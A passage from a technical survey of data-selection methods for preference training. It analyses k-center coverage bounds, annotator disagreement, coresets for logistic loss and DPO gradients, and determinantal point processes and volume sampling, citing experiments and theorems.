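Even a correct bound is uninformative if it exceeds the largest possible loss, L. To find out when that happens, Equilbey considers pools in which every label is certain and defines Δ as the smallest distance between two points with different labels. The probability of a label changes from 0 to 1 over that distance, so λ_label is at least 1/Δ. The radius must therefore be smaller than Δ/C for the bound to be below L.

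This requirement is severe. If the radius is below Δ, every pool point has the same label as its nearest selected point, so copying those labels would label the whole pool correctly. With ten classes, the theorem requires a radius ten times smaller than Δ.

Equilbey also derives a better bound, which replaces the largest distance with the mean distance from a pool point to its nearest selected point, and drops the factor C:

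average loss on the pool ≤ weighted loss on S + (λ_loss + L λ_label) × mean distance + √( L² ln(1/γ) / 2n )

Each selected point is weighted by the share of the pool that is closer to it than to any other selected point. This version allows the training loss to be above zero, but it still requires the labels at the selected points to be certain.

A third bound makes no assumption about label probabilities. It uses the impurity of the selection, which is the share of pool points whose nearest selected point has a different label. The pool loss and the weighted loss on S differ by at most L times the impurity plus λ_loss times the mean distance, where mismatched points count as having zero distance. Computing the impurity requires labels for the whole pool, so it can be done in advance when pruning a labelled pool but not when deciding what to label.

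The mean distance is the objective of k-medoids, which resembles facility location but uses distances instead of similarities. Equilbey measured how much of two image pools each method had to label before its distance fell below Δ. For the second pool, a sample of MNIST's handwritten digits, Equilbey tried eight distance measures.

| Pool | k-center, largest distance below Δ | k-medoids, mean distance below Δ |
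|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1,297 images | 54% of the pool | 7% |
| MNIST, 2,000 images | 88–93% | 21–36% |

At the original scale of Δ/C, the developer would have to label everything. Measuring distances with networks already trained on up to 20,000 other labelled digits made little difference to the k-center figures. With 148 labels or fewer, as in Equilbey's main experiments, the original bound exceeded 10 in every run on these two pools, although the quantity it bounds cannot exceed 1. The mean-distance bound was never informative at those label counts either. Larger pools would make matters worse, because adding points can reduce Δ but never increase it, and can never reduce the radius of a given selection.

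### Radius and accuracy in experiments

A bound that is far too large could still be useful for choosing data if a smaller radius reliably went with a better model. Equilbey tests this with a measure called misalignment, which compares pairs of equal-sized selections from the same pool. Misalignment is the share of pairs in which the selection with the smaller radius has the larger gap between pool loss and training loss, with ties counted as half. A value of 0 means that the smaller radius always comes with the smaller gap, 0.5 means no consistent relation, and anything higher means that a smaller radius tends to come with a larger gap. The measure can also use test error in place of the gap.

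Each run started with 20 random labelled points and added 8 to 128 more, chosen by random sampling, k-center or k-medoids. Equilbey then trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, and repeated the procedure 50 times. Besides the two image pools, Equilbey used an artificial pool of 600 points from two overlapping classes.

The radius conflicted with the gap on the artificial pool and on MNIST pixels, but agreed with it on the digits pool at larger budgets. Part of this variation arose because the gap sometimes differed between methods only because their training losses did. Test error is easier to interpret, and k-center's results on it were mixed. On MNIST, k-center was less accurate than random sampling under all four distances that did not use labels. It achieved the smallest radius by choosing isolated images, which left most of the pool farther from the nearest labelled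 example than random sampling did. On the digits pool, k-center beat random sampling by 1.3 percentage points at the largest budget. It also beat random sampling on MNIST at every budget when Equilbey retrained a small neural network after each batch and measured distances in its hidden layer.

By contrast, k-medoids beat random sampling on both image pools in every setting. At the largest budget, it led by 3.1 points on digits and 4.4 on MNIST pixels. It chose points in dense regions, so more of the pool had a nearest neighbour with the right label. On the artificial pool, where the classes overlap, it made little difference.

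Sener and Savarese had reported nearly the opposite. In their experiments, k-center beat every alternative on three image datasets. k-medoids did poorly, which they attributed to it missing the tails of the data. The number of labels may explain the conflict, since they trained a 16-layer network on thousands of labelled images, while Equilbey used at most 148. *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens* (2022) argues that covering the entire pool makes sense with a large budget, but that with a small one it is better to fix the radius and cover as much of the pool as possible.

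Equilbey's experiments use small pools, a single round of selection and mostly linear models, and the one neural network has a single hidden layer. They therefore can't settle how well k-center would work with a large language model. The figures for Δ are more robust because they depend only on the points and their labels. Work on language models also provides some evidence that random sampling is hard to beat on coverage. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) found that random subsets already represented their single-task pools well.

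### When annotators disagree

To apply the theorem to preference data, we can treat a prompt with two responses in a fixed order as a point and the winning response as its label, so C = 2. The embedding must represent all three texts. If it represents only the prompt, all pairs of responses to that prompt map to the same point, and smoothness would require annotators to favour the first response equally often for every pair.

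Suppose 25 percent of annotators disagree with the majority about some pair. No model can have zero loss for both labels. A model that picks the majority's choice is wrong a quarter of the time, so its conditional risk is 0.25. With the DPO loss, the best margin for this pair is ln 3, or 1.10, and the expected loss is 0.56. Training until the margin reaches 5 would cut the loss on the majority label to 0.007, but the loss on the minority label would be 5.007 and the expected loss 1.26. Pushing the training loss toward zero thus moves the model away from the condition that the proof needs. The DPO loss also has no maximum, so L is infinite unless one limits the margin.

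One can repair the proof by keeping the remaining risk in step 3. If the conditional risk is 0.25 at every selected pair, the bound on the expected pool loss can't fall below 0.25, however small the radius. The theorem is a poor fit for data this noisy because it gives no reason to collect repeated labels. Asking more people about the same pair would give a better estimate of how opinion splits, but it wouldn't shrink the radius.

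In practice, annotators often disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found conflicting preferences in 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and in 24 percent of the pairs in HelpSteer2. More than three-quarters of the disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt, and most came from differing tastes rather than mistakes.

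People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days and chose the same side in 68 percent of 75 cases. That rate would result if, on every comparison, each person independently chose one side with 80 percent probability and the other with 20 percent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes an annotator who scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Averaging may not remove such noise, because in that paper's harm ratings the less consistent annotators were also more lenient, by about 13 points out of 100.

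If a developer instead treats every recorded label as certain, any pair that two annotators label differently becomes two points at distance zero with different labels. Δ is then zero, so no radius is small enough.

### Responses that differ by one word

The theorem also assumes that label probabilities change slowly with distance, but a single word can reverse a preference. Suppose someone asks about two medicines that are dangerous in combination, and the two responses are "It is safe to take them together" and "Ask a pharmacist". Perhaps 5 percent of well-informed annotators would choose the first response, but adding "not" before "safe" might raise that to 95 percent.

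Embeddings often place such sentences very close together. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) compared a headline about polar bear DNA with a paraphrase and with its own negation. Across nine embedding models, the cosine similarity was 0.82 to 0.95 for the paraphrase and 0.93 to 0.97 for the negation, and no model placed the paraphrase closer. This example is worse than typical. In a larger test, paraphrases that people rated as nearly equivalent were closer than negations 77 percent of the time. A negating word has even less effect in longer texts. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), negating one of two nearly identical long sentences raised their similarity slightly, from 0.96 to 0.98.

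Any pool without exact duplicates has a finite λ_label, but it may be too large for the bound to be useful. If the two medicine pairs have a cosine similarity of 0.98, the distance between them is 0.2. The probability changes by 0.9 over that distance, so λ_label is at least 4.5. Equilbey proves that the label term of the original bound can be halved, which makes it 4.5 × δ here. A model that gives each response a 50 percent chance has a loss of 0.5, so the bound can be lower than that only if δ is below 0.11, which corresponds to a similarity above 0.994. For each pair in the pool, the subset would need an example closer to that pair than the pair's own negation is.

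This is a problem with the distance more than with the embedding. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026), a study of models that embed both images and text, found that adding "not" moves a text's embedding by 31 percent of its length, in a fairly consistent direction. For vectors of equal length, that shift corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.95, which is compatible with Cao's finding. The embedding registers the negation, but the change adds little to the total distance. Cao made embeddings more sensitive to negation just by reweighting their dimensions, and a distance learned from preference labels might do the same for other distinctions that matter to annotators. The theorem permits such a distance, but the developer has to obtain it before knowing the pool's labels.

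### Why worst-case coverage still appeals

The theorem is about averages, but the first three steps of its proof hold for each pool point separately, so under the assumptions no point in the pool has an expected loss above δ (λ_loss + λ_label L C). A bound on the average is much weaker, because an average loss of 0.01 over 60,000 pairs could include a loss of 1 on 600 of them, possibly all of one dangerous kind.

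The geometric part of the bound needs no assumptions about labels or losses. If the radius is δ, every pool point is within δ of a selected example. This appeals to people who worry about rare failures. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated over 410,000 scenarios that force a model to trade one value against another. To pick a varied subset, they chose k-center over facility location specifically to include outliers. *AMPO* (2025), a preference-training method, takes the worst-rated response from every cluster because small clusters may contain rare but severe failures.

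Testing is the easier case for k-center because the researchers run the models on each selected scenario and observe the results. In training, a selected example must also teach the model something that carries over to its neighbours, which again depends on smoothness and clean labels. Neither use covers harmful requests missing from the pool.

Worst-case coverage also spends the budget on unusual examples. Arabelly, Nemade and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs*, warn that k-center often selects remote, one-off ones. In a preference pool, such an example might be a rare attempt to get dangerous advice or a garbled web page, and distance alone doesn't distinguish the two. To handle outliers, Sener and Savarese added a slower optimisation step that may leave up to one in 10,000 unlabelled points uncovered. In a pool of 60,000 pairs,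 the guarantee could then exclude up to six, most likely those least like the rest of the pool.

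## Weighted coresets that approximate the loss or its gradient

The k-center bound uses each selected pair to represent the pool pairs around it, but in training that pair counts only once, however many neighbours it represents. A coreset corrects this by giving each selected pair a weight. The second claim in the chain is that this weighted subset approximates the pool's total loss or total gradient.

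### Matching the loss everywhere or the gradient in one place

The simplest case is a reward model that is linear in fixed features, for which a pair's margin is w·z. Each pair's loss is −log σ(w·z), so the loss over the pool is

f(w) = sum over the pool of log(1 + exp(−w·z))

This is logistic regression on the difference vectors, with the same label for every pair. It has no intercept (the constant that logistic regression usually adds to every prediction) because a constant added to both rewards cancels.

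A strong coreset is a weighted subset whose loss f_S stays within a factor of 1 ± ε of the pool's loss for every parameter setting:

(1 − ε) f(w) ≤ f_S(w) ≤ (1 + ε) f(w) for all w

If a developer minimises f_S, the resulting model's loss on the pool is at most (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) times the lowest possible, or 1.22 times for ε = 0.1. The inequality holds at whatever parameters training reaches, regardless of the algorithm or stopping point. *Provable Data Subset Selection For Efficient Neural Network Training* (Tukan, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "weak coreset" for one that satisfies the inequality only for some parameter settings.

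Matching the gradient at the current parameters is far easier. With d features, d + 1 suitably weighted pairs can always reproduce the pool's average gradient exactly at one parameter setting, by Carathéodory's theorem. But the gradients may differ once the parameters change. Take a pool of three pairs with one feature, where z is 4, 2 and −2. Each pair's gradient is −(1 − σ(wz))z, so at w = 0 the three gradients sum to −2. The pair with z = 2 and a weight of 2 also gives −2. At w = 1, the pool's gradient is +1.45 and the subset's is −0.48, so they push w in opposite directions. Training on the pool settles at w = 0.38. Training on the subset increases w forever, because the subset has no pair with a negative z.

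### From gradient error to facility location

Mirzasoleiman and colleagues wanted a subset that a developer can find before training and that matches the gradient at all parameter settings. Their method, CRAIG, starts from a bound on the error at a single setting. Here gᵢ denotes the gradient of pool point i.

1. Assign every pool point to one of the selected points.
2. Replace each pool gradient with that of its assigned point. The total is now a weighted sum of the selected gradients, and each weight is the number of pool points assigned to that selected point.
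3. The error is the length of the sum of all the differences between the original gradients and their replacements. By the triangle inequality, it is at most the sum of the lengths of those differences.
4. This sum is smallest when every point is assigned to the selected point with the nearest gradient.

Hence

gradient error ≤ sum over the pool of the distance from gᵢ to the nearest selected gradient

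The weights are essential to the argument. If 95 of 100 pairs each push a parameter up by 1 and the other five each push it down by 10, the total push is 95 − 50 = +45. One pair of each kind, with weights of 95 and 5, gives the same total. With equal weights of 50, the total is 50 − 500 = −450, and the parameter moves the wrong way. A diverse subset is especially likely to need unequal weights because it takes few examples from crowded regions.

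Minimising the right-hand side is a facility location problem. Mirzasoleiman and colleagues add an imaginary reference point and score a subset by how much it lowers the sum from its value with that point alone. This score is monotone and submodular, so the greedy algorithm reaches at least 63 percent of the best score. However, a subset with a high score can still leave a large error. If the sum starts at 100 and the best subset would bring it down to 5, the greedy algorithm is guaranteed to reduce it by only about 60, which leaves about 40. A developer can instead keep adding points until the sum falls below a chosen limit.

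To cover all parameter settings, CRAIG replaces each distance between gradients with the largest value it can take during training. For logistic regression, this value is at most a constant times the distance between the features, provided that the parameters stay bounded and the two points have the same label. Preference pairs meet the label condition automatically when difference vectors represent them. If no z is longer than 1, the distance between two pairs' gradients is at most

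(1 + ‖w‖/4) × ‖z₁ − z₂‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Coverage of difference vectors therefore controls the gradient error of a linear reward model. Coverage of prompts doesn't, because reversing a label reverses the gradient at w = 0 but leaves the prompt where it was.

CRAIG's bound doesn't account for errors canceling out, which random sampling relies on. If no gradient is longer than 1, the average gradient of 10,000 randomly chosen pairs typically differs from the pool's by at most about 0.01 at any given parameter setting, however many features there are. For CRAIG's bound to match that, the distance from each pool gradient to the nearest selected one would have to average at most 0.01, which is hard to achieve in high dimensions. In practice, CRAIG's error can be much smaller than its bound. When Mirzasoleiman and colleagues measured the gradients in a logistic regression,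 their subset came closer to the full gradient than random subsets of the same size did.

### What the convergence result needs

A small gradient error leads to a similar model only if the loss is curved enough. Suppose the pool's loss is strongly convex with constant κ, which means that its gradient at any distance t from the minimum has length at least κt. Suppose also that the subset's gradient always differs from the pool's by at most ε. Training on the subset converges to a point where the subset's gradient is zero, so the pool's gradient there has length at most ε. That point is therefore within ε/κ of the full-data optimum.

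The theorem of Mirzasoleiman and colleagues also covers training. If the loss is strongly convex and each example's gradient changes smoothly, training on the weighted subset with shrinking gradient steps ends within 2ε/κ of the optimum, in the same number of passes as training on the full data. Including selection time, the measured speedups were up to 6 times for logistic regression and 3 times for deep networks.

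The logistic loss flattens as margins grow, so on its own it is not strongly convex over all w. The curvature has to come from a penalty on large parameters, which had a strength of only 10⁻⁵ in the logistic regression experiments. If the penalty supplied all the curvature, an average gradient error of 0.01 would allow the parameters to end up 2,000 units from the optimum. According to a footnote in the paper, matching the gradient may take nearly the whole pool in the worst case, although small subsets were enough in the experiments.

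### Pools that no coreset can shrink

For preference data, that worst case is easy to construct. A pool is separable if some w gives every pair a positive margin. Any pool with linearly independent difference vectors is separable, because some w then satisfies w·z = 1 for every pair. For example, w = (1, −2) gives a margin of 1 to both difference vectors (1, 0) and (−1, −1) from the frozen process and the neighbour.

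Linear independence also means that a strong coreset made of pool pairs must contain the entire pool. For any pair i, we can choose w so that pair i has a margin of 0 and all the others have a margin of 20. The pool's loss is then about ln 2 = 0.693, nearly all of it from pair i. In a subset that leaves out pair i, every example has a loss of about two billionths, and raising the margins further makes that loss as small as we like. No fixed weights can therefore make the subset's loss approximate the pool's for every w.

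This is realistic when there are many features. Many language models have 4,096 or more features in their last layer, and any set of up to 4,096 pairs could well have independent difference vectors.

Having few features doesn't solve the problem. Munteanu, Sohler and colleagues (2018), in *On Coresets for Logistic Regression*, proved that some pools of n points in a plane have no coreset with fewer than the order of n/log n points. Their hard pools lie on an arc of a circle, and all their points have the same label. A straight line can cut off any one of these points from the rest. Now add a point with the opposite label just inside the arc:

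- If the pool has no point at that position, a line can separate the two labels, and the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero.
- If it has one, no line separates them, and the loss is at least ln 2.

Anyone with an accurate summary of the pool's loss could use this test to find out which positions are occupied, so the summary must hold roughly one bit per position. The result applies even if the coreset is allowed to include points that were never in the pool.

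The lines in this proof need not pass through the origin, so the model has an intercept, which a preference model lacks. But a third feature can replace the intercept if the preferred response exceeds the rejected one by the same amount on that feature in every pair on the arc, for example by having one more heading.

### Sensitivity and the complexity measure

The obstacle in both examples is that a single pair can make up almost the whole loss. A pair's sensitivity is the largest share of the pool's loss that the pair can account for at any w.

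Sensitivity sampling draws pairs at random with probabilities proportional to upper bounds on their sensitivities, and weights each drawn pair by the inverse of its probability. The weighted loss equals the pool's loss on average. The number of draws needed for a strong coreset grows with the sum of the bounds. If the vectors are linearly independent, every sensitivity is essentially 1, so the sum is n and the coreset is no smaller than the pool.

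Munteanu and colleagues identified a property that prevents this. For each direction w, they divide the total margin of the pairs it orders correctly by the total absolute margin of the pairs it orders wrongly. Their complexity measure μ is the largest such ratio over all directions. If nine pairs have z = 1 and a tenth has z = −1, then μ = 9. If all ten have z = 1, the denominator can be zero and μ is infinite, as it is for every separable pool.

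A pool with a small μ has a small coreset. *The Space Complexity of Approximating Logistic Loss* (Dexter, Drineas and Khanna, 2024) reports that the best known construction needs about dμ/ε² points, ignoring logarithmic factors. It proves that any summary of the data, coreset or not, needs space at least on the order of d/ε² for some pools with small μ, and of dμ for a fixed ε, which leaves little room for improvement. The paper also shows how to compute μ exactly by linear programming, although Munteanu and colleagues had conjectured that computing it was hard.

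For a reward model with 4,096 features, μ = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives a coreset of about 2 million pairs, nearly eight times the size of Dolci-Instruct-DPO. With ten features, it gives 5,000 pairs. The theory is therefore useful for compressing a large pool with few features, but not for a typical preference pool with features from a language model.

As with the other guarantees, the method can work where its bound is uninformative. Munteanu and colleagues tested their method on a spam classification dataset of 350,000 web pages, with 127 features and an estimated μ of 4.39. Their bound on the total sensitivity is about 1.3 million, though the true total can't exceed the number of pages, 350,000. Their sampling was still more accurate than uniform sampling on this dataset and two others. On the hardest, a set of network connections with an estimated μ of 35, the loss under uniform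 sampling stayed more than 15 percent from the optimum, while the loss under their sampling came within 4 percent.

### One contradictory pair

A mislabelled pair can be the most important member of a coreset. Suppose a pool would be separable without one pair, and every w that orders the other pairs correctly gets this one wrong. Scaling up such a w reduces the loss on the others towards zero, but the loss on this pair never falls below ln 2. Its sensitivity is therefore 1, and any strong coreset made of pool pairs must include it.

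For example, suppose 9,999 pairs have z = 1, meaning the annotator preferred the candid answer to the flattering one, and one pair has z = −1 because an annotator clicked the wrong button. The loss is smallest at w = ln 9,999 ≈ 9.21, where the mistaken pair still accounts for 90 percent of it. A coreset with one pair of each kind, weighted 9,999 and 1, reproduces the pool's loss exactly, including the mistaken pair's contribution. Here μ is 9,999, so the general formula doesn't predict such a small coreset. This shows that a small μ, though sufficient for compression, isn't necessary.

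A random subset of 1,000 pairs misses the mistake nine times out of ten, and w then grows without limit. If the subset does include it, the best w is ln 999 = 6.91. Both outcomes fail the standard of a strong coreset, which preserves the pool's loss, including the loss from its errors. Yet all of these models favour the candid answer with a probability of at least 99.9 percent, and a developer would want to leave out the mistake.

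In other pools, missing a few pairs can greatly increase the loss. An example from Munteanu and colleagues, adapted to preference data, has 100,000 pairs in which the preferred response is one word shorter than the rejected one, and two in which it is 50,000 words longer. With length as the only feature, the two groups balance, so the best w is 0 and μ is 1. A random subset of 1,000 pairs misses both long responses 98 percent of the time, and training on it makes w ever more negative. At w = −10, the loss on the full pool is about 1 million, compared with 69,000 at the optimum. Sensitivity sampling would almost certainly include the two unusual pairs. Limiting the length of the difference vectors would also prevent the problem, but it would change the objective.

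### Ways to restore small coresets

The impossibility results depend on extreme parameter values, such as those that give all but one pair a huge margin. If training never goes there, the coreset doesn't need to be accurate there. When all margins lie between −R and R, no pair's loss can be more than log(1 + eᴿ)/log(1 + e⁻ᴿ) times another's. The same ratio limits the total sensitivity, whatever the size of the pool:

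| Largest margin R | Highest probability the model can give a response | Limit on total sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 4.2 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 746 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 220,000 |

When margins are small, small coresets exist even for separable pools. But the bound on sensitivity behind this result is the same for every pair, so sensitivity sampling based on it is uniform sampling, and the random baseline has the same guarantee.

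In other models too, the guaranteed coreset size can be very large even when the parameters are bounded. Tukan and colleagues studied radial basis function networks, whose units respond to the distance between an input and a centre. Without restrictions, the total sensitivity can again grow in proportion to the pool. If the centres stay within a radius R of the origin, a coreset exists whose size does not depend on the pool's, but the size includes a factor of e^(12R²). This factor is about 163,000 for R = 1 and 7 × 10²⁰ for R = 2.

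A penalty on large parameters also keeps margins small. Dexter, Khanna and colleagues (2023), in *Feature space sketching for logistic regression*, note that it can only improve a coreset's relative accuracy, because the developer can compute the penalty exactly. How much it helps depends on its strength. If the penalty on the average loss is κ‖w‖²/2, the optimum is within √(2 ln 2/κ) of zero, since otherwise w = 0 would have a lower total. For κ = 10⁻⁵, this distance is 372, far too large to be useful. For κ = 1, it is 1.18, and if no z is longer than 1, the total sensitivity within that distance is at most 5.4. However, the trained model could then never give any response a probability above 76 percent.

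DPO's β multiplies the log-probability ratios inside the margin, so it doesn't act as such a penalty. If the model can order every pair correctly, the loss keeps falling as the margins grow, for any positive β. In practice, the margins stay finite because training stops.

Even a perfect strong coreset preserves only the loss on the pool. Dexter, Khanna and colleagues point out that such guarantees have no known connection to how well a logistic regression performs on new data.

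### Selecting again during training

A coreset can also match the gradient only near the current parameters, rather than at all parameter settings. This is the usual approach for neural networks, because nobody can bound in advance how their gradients will change. When Mirzasoleiman and colleagues applied CRAIG to deep networks, they compared examples by the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of the last layer, which takes little computation. They selected a new subset every epoch (one pass through the training data) or every five epochs.

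Waiting a full epoch to select a new subset may be too long. Yang, Kang and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Towards Sustainable Learning*, trained an image classifier on CRAIG subsets and found that the gradient error could become very large after a few steps. They also found that very large weights on a few examples cause a problem, because networks train on small random batches and a batch's gradient then depends heavily on whether it contains one of those examples.

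Pooladzandi, Davini and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Adaptive Second Order Coresets for Data-efficient Machine Learning*, explain why a match can fail so quickly. Two examples may have the same gradient now but different curvature, so their gradients separate as soon as the parameters move. Their method therefore rescales gradients by an estimate of the curvature before comparing them. Its guarantee for neural networks assumes that the squared gradient norm is always at least some positive constant times the loss, which implies that the loss is zero wherever the gradient is zero. Preference data violates this assumption when annotators disagree. If two annotators label the same pair in opposite ways, the two labels have a combined loss of at least 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39, so the gradient can be zero where the loss is not.

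CREST, the method of Yang and colleagues, has a guarantee that doesn't require that assumption. It draws several random samples from the pool and picks from each a small batch that matches the sample's gradient. It then uses a quadratic approximation to predict how the loss will change, and selects new batches when the prediction is too far from the measured loss. If the bias in the gradient stays small relative to the gradient itself, training will at some point reach parameters where the pool's gradient is nearly zero. Training with CREST was 1.7 to 2.5 times faster than training on all the data, with a small drop in accuracy.

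This guarantee is weaker than CRAIG's. A neural network's loss can have many points where the gradient is near zero, and models at different points may behave differently. So the result shows that training makes progress, but not the third claim in the chain, that the model is close to the one trained on the full pool.

Work on larger models has continued in this direction. In *GRACE*, Tang, Li and Chen (2026) criticise methods that fix a language model's training subset in advance. Their method periodically checks whether gradient-based scores have changed, recomputes them for some examples, and passes the updates to similar ones. *GLOBE* (2026) instead selects examples to match both the average and the spread of the gradients along a whole training run. Other methods still use a single subset. In a version of CRAIG described in *Coresets from Trajectories* (2025), a small proxy network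 trains on all the data, CRAIG selects examples at several stages of that run, and the large model trains on the combined selection. The theory doesn't cover the transfer from the proxy to the large model.

### Why the DPO gradient moves

By the chain rule, the gradient of the DPO loss on a pair is −(1 − σ(m)) φ, where φ is the gradient of the margin. The reference model is fixed, so only the policy's terms contribute to it:

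φ = β × ( gradient of log π(y⁺|x) − gradient of log π(y⁻|x) )

The DPO loss gradient has the same form as the linear reward model's, with φ in place of z. Unlike z, which is fixed, φ depends on the parameters, so both factors of the DPO gradient depend on them.

The first factor starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the pair's margin grows. If one pair's margin rises to 3 and another's falls to −1, the factors become 0.047 and 0.731. The second pair's factor is then about 15 times the first pair's, although the two were equal at the start, and coreset weights chosen at the start don't reflect this change. The linear model has the same problem, but the bound (1 + ‖w‖/4) × ‖z₁ − z₂‖ accounts for it.

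The second factor, the vector φ, can change direction during training. Suppose a toy model has three parameters, a, b and c, and one pair has the margin a × b while another has a × c. At the start, a = 0 and b = c = 1, so φ, which lists the derivatives with respect to a, b and c, is (1, 0, 0) for both pairs. They look like duplicates, and a gradient-based method would keep one of them, say the first, with a weight of 2. If a rises to 1 while b and c stay the same, the vectors become (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). The full gradient is then proportional to (2, 1, 1) and the subset's to (2, 2, 0), an error of 58 percent. Training on the subset would never update c, because the margin of the remaining pair doesn't depend on it.

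A single selection made before training can thus be perfect at the start but have no guarantee for the rest of the run. The guarantee lasts if the developer trains only a linear reward on frozen features. In a short fine-tuning run, φ may also change so little that the selection remains good enough, which a developer could check by comparing gradients at the start and the end.

*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a simple selection rule at the start, when the policy equals the reference model. Later in training, it estimates margins with an earlier or auxiliary model, on the grounds that the policy generating the candidate pairs is often still close to the current one. Such an estimate can update the first factor, but a margin alone doesn't show how the direction of φ has changed. Measuring that change requires computing new gradients for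 the pool, or at least for a random part of it, which uses some of the computation that selection was meant to save. It also requires labels, because swapping the preferred and rejected responses reverses φ. Gradient coresets are therefore suited to pruning or faster training on labelled pairs, but they can't be used to choose which pairs to label.

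## Determinantal point processes and optimal design

Unlike gradient coresets, methods based on determinants can help a developer decide which pairs to send to annotators. Some treat the determinant as a probability and draw a varied subset at random, with guarantees that can hold whatever labels the annotators give. Others treat it as a measure of information and maximise it. This makes sense only with a statistical model of the labels, but under such a model the argument covers every step from the choice of pairs to the quality of the trained policy.

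### Turning volume into probability

A determinantal point process, or DPP, draws a random subset S of the pool with probability

P(S) = det(L_S) / det(I + L)

where L holds the similarity between every two items, and L_S keeps only the rows and columns of the items in S. For two items that have similarity 1 to themselves and s to each other, det(L_S) = 1 − s². A similarity of 0.9 gives 0.19, and a similarity of 0 gives 1.

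A pool of just these two items has four possible subsets. The empty set and the two single items each have a determinant of 1. With similarity 0, all four subsets are equally likely, so the DPP draws both items 25 percent of the time. With similarity 0.9, it draws both about 6 percent of the time (0.19/3.19).

A DPP draws a random number of items, which is inconvenient for someone with a fixed budget. A k-DPP draws only sets of size k, still with probability proportional to their determinants. In the earlier pool of four preference pairs, a and b are near-duplicates, and so are c and d. With a budget of two, {a, b} and {c, d} each have a determinant of 0.19, and the other four sets each have 0.99. The k-DPP therefore draws two near-duplicates 9 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for the random baseline.

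If the similarities are inner products of feature vectors, any set with more items than features has a determinant of zero, so a DPP with 4,096 features can draw at most 4,096 items. Wang and colleagues avoid this limit by using the similarity exp(−γd²), where d is the distance between two items, because every set of distinct items then has a positive determinant.

### Drawing and maximising

Most papers that apply DPPs to language-model data don't sample from them but search greedily for the most likely subset, as Wang and colleagues do. The greedy algorithm has weak guarantees for the determinant of the set it finds, but it lacks the statistical guarantees of sampling. Those require every item to have a known, nonzero chance of selection, so that a sampled item can be weighted to represent similar items that were missed. A deterministic method gives the items it leaves out no chance of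 selection, and no weighting can correct for that.

*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) uses both approaches to choose K varied answers from N that a language model has generated. The researchers proved that, for the sampling version, the distribution of the chosen sets approaches that of the ideal DPP over all possible texts, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/N. They have no such result for the greedy version. Both versions multiply each answer's embedding by a quality score, but the greedy version needed much flatter scores to avoid collecting near-copies of the best answer.

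Maximising a log-determinant can also give odd results when items may go missing, as when an annotator skips a pair. *Reliability-Aware Determinantal Point Processes for Robust Informative Data Selection* (Sarlak and Razi, 2026) replaces a missing item's vector with zeros. The determinant is then zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so any set with even one member that might fail to arrive has an expected score of minus infinity. To fix this, the paper adds a small constant ε, which turns the risk of failure into a finite penalty for each item. With ε = 0.01, a 10 percent risk lowers the score by 0.92, while making one of two unrelated items a near-duplicate of the other lowers it by 1.66. With ε = 0.0001, the same risk lowers it by 1.84. The choice of ε, which has no obvious right value, therefore determines whether the method favours an unreliable item or a redundant one.

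### Volume sampling for least squares

The cleanest sampling guarantee concerns linear regression. With d features, volume sampling draws d examples with probability proportional to the squared volume that their feature vectors span, which makes it a k-DPP with k = d. Dereziński and Warmuth (2017), in *Unbiased estimates for linear regression via volume sampling*, considered a learner who knows the features of n examples but can afford to label only a few. The learner fits a linear model to the labelled examples by least squares. They proved that with d labels, the model's expected squared error on all n examples is exactly d + 1 times the smallest possible. (If some sets of d feature vectors are linearly dependent, it is at most that.)

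The theorem holds for any labels, even ones chosen by an adversary, provided that the adversary can't predict the draw. The fitted weights are also unbiased, meaning that their average over all possible draws equals the weights fitted to the full data. Averaging the weights from k separate draws therefore reduces the factor from d + 1 to 1 + d/k. With ten features, coming within 10 percent of the smallest possible error takes 100 draws, or 1,000 labels.

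The guarantee depends on random selection. Suppose there are 1,000 examples with a single feature that always equals 1, and every label is 1 except for a single 0. The best prediction is 0.999, with a total squared error of 0.999. If a deterministic rule picks the example labelled 0, the error is 999, a thousand times the minimum. Volume sampling picks that example with probability 1 in 1,000, so its expected error is twice the minimum, which matches the theorem. Uniform sampling does equally well here because all the examples have the same features. Greedy maximisation of the determinant is deterministic, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

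Volume sampling does better than independent draws when some directions are easy to miss. If a pool contains the same number of copies of each of 100 linearly independent examples, including all 100 takes about 519 labels on average with independent draws and exactly 100 with volume sampling.

With more than d labels, however, the method can do badly. Dereziński, Warmuth and Hsu (2018), in *Leveraged volume sampling for linear regression*, constructed pools in which it has more than a 25 percent chance of an error at least 1.5 times the minimum, even with half the pool labelled. As the sample grows, examples become more equally likely to be included, so the method often misses a few that strongly influence the fit. Their corrected method samples with replacement, draws influential examples more often, and gives them smaller weights to compensate. With on the order of d log d + d/ε labels,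 its error is at most 1 + ε times the minimum with high probability. Dereziński (2019), in *Unbiased estimators for random design regression*, proved a similar bound for the error on the whole distribution the data come from, which includes new examples.

These guarantees all assume squared error. The theorems would apply if a developer coded the preferred side of each comparison as +1 or −1 and fit the difference vectors by least squares, but they don't cover the logistic loss that reward models and DPO use. If the pool is separable, its logistic loss can get arbitrarily close to zero. A model trained on a few labels could stay within a constant factor of that only if it also ordered every unlabelled pair correctly.

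### DPP samples as coresets

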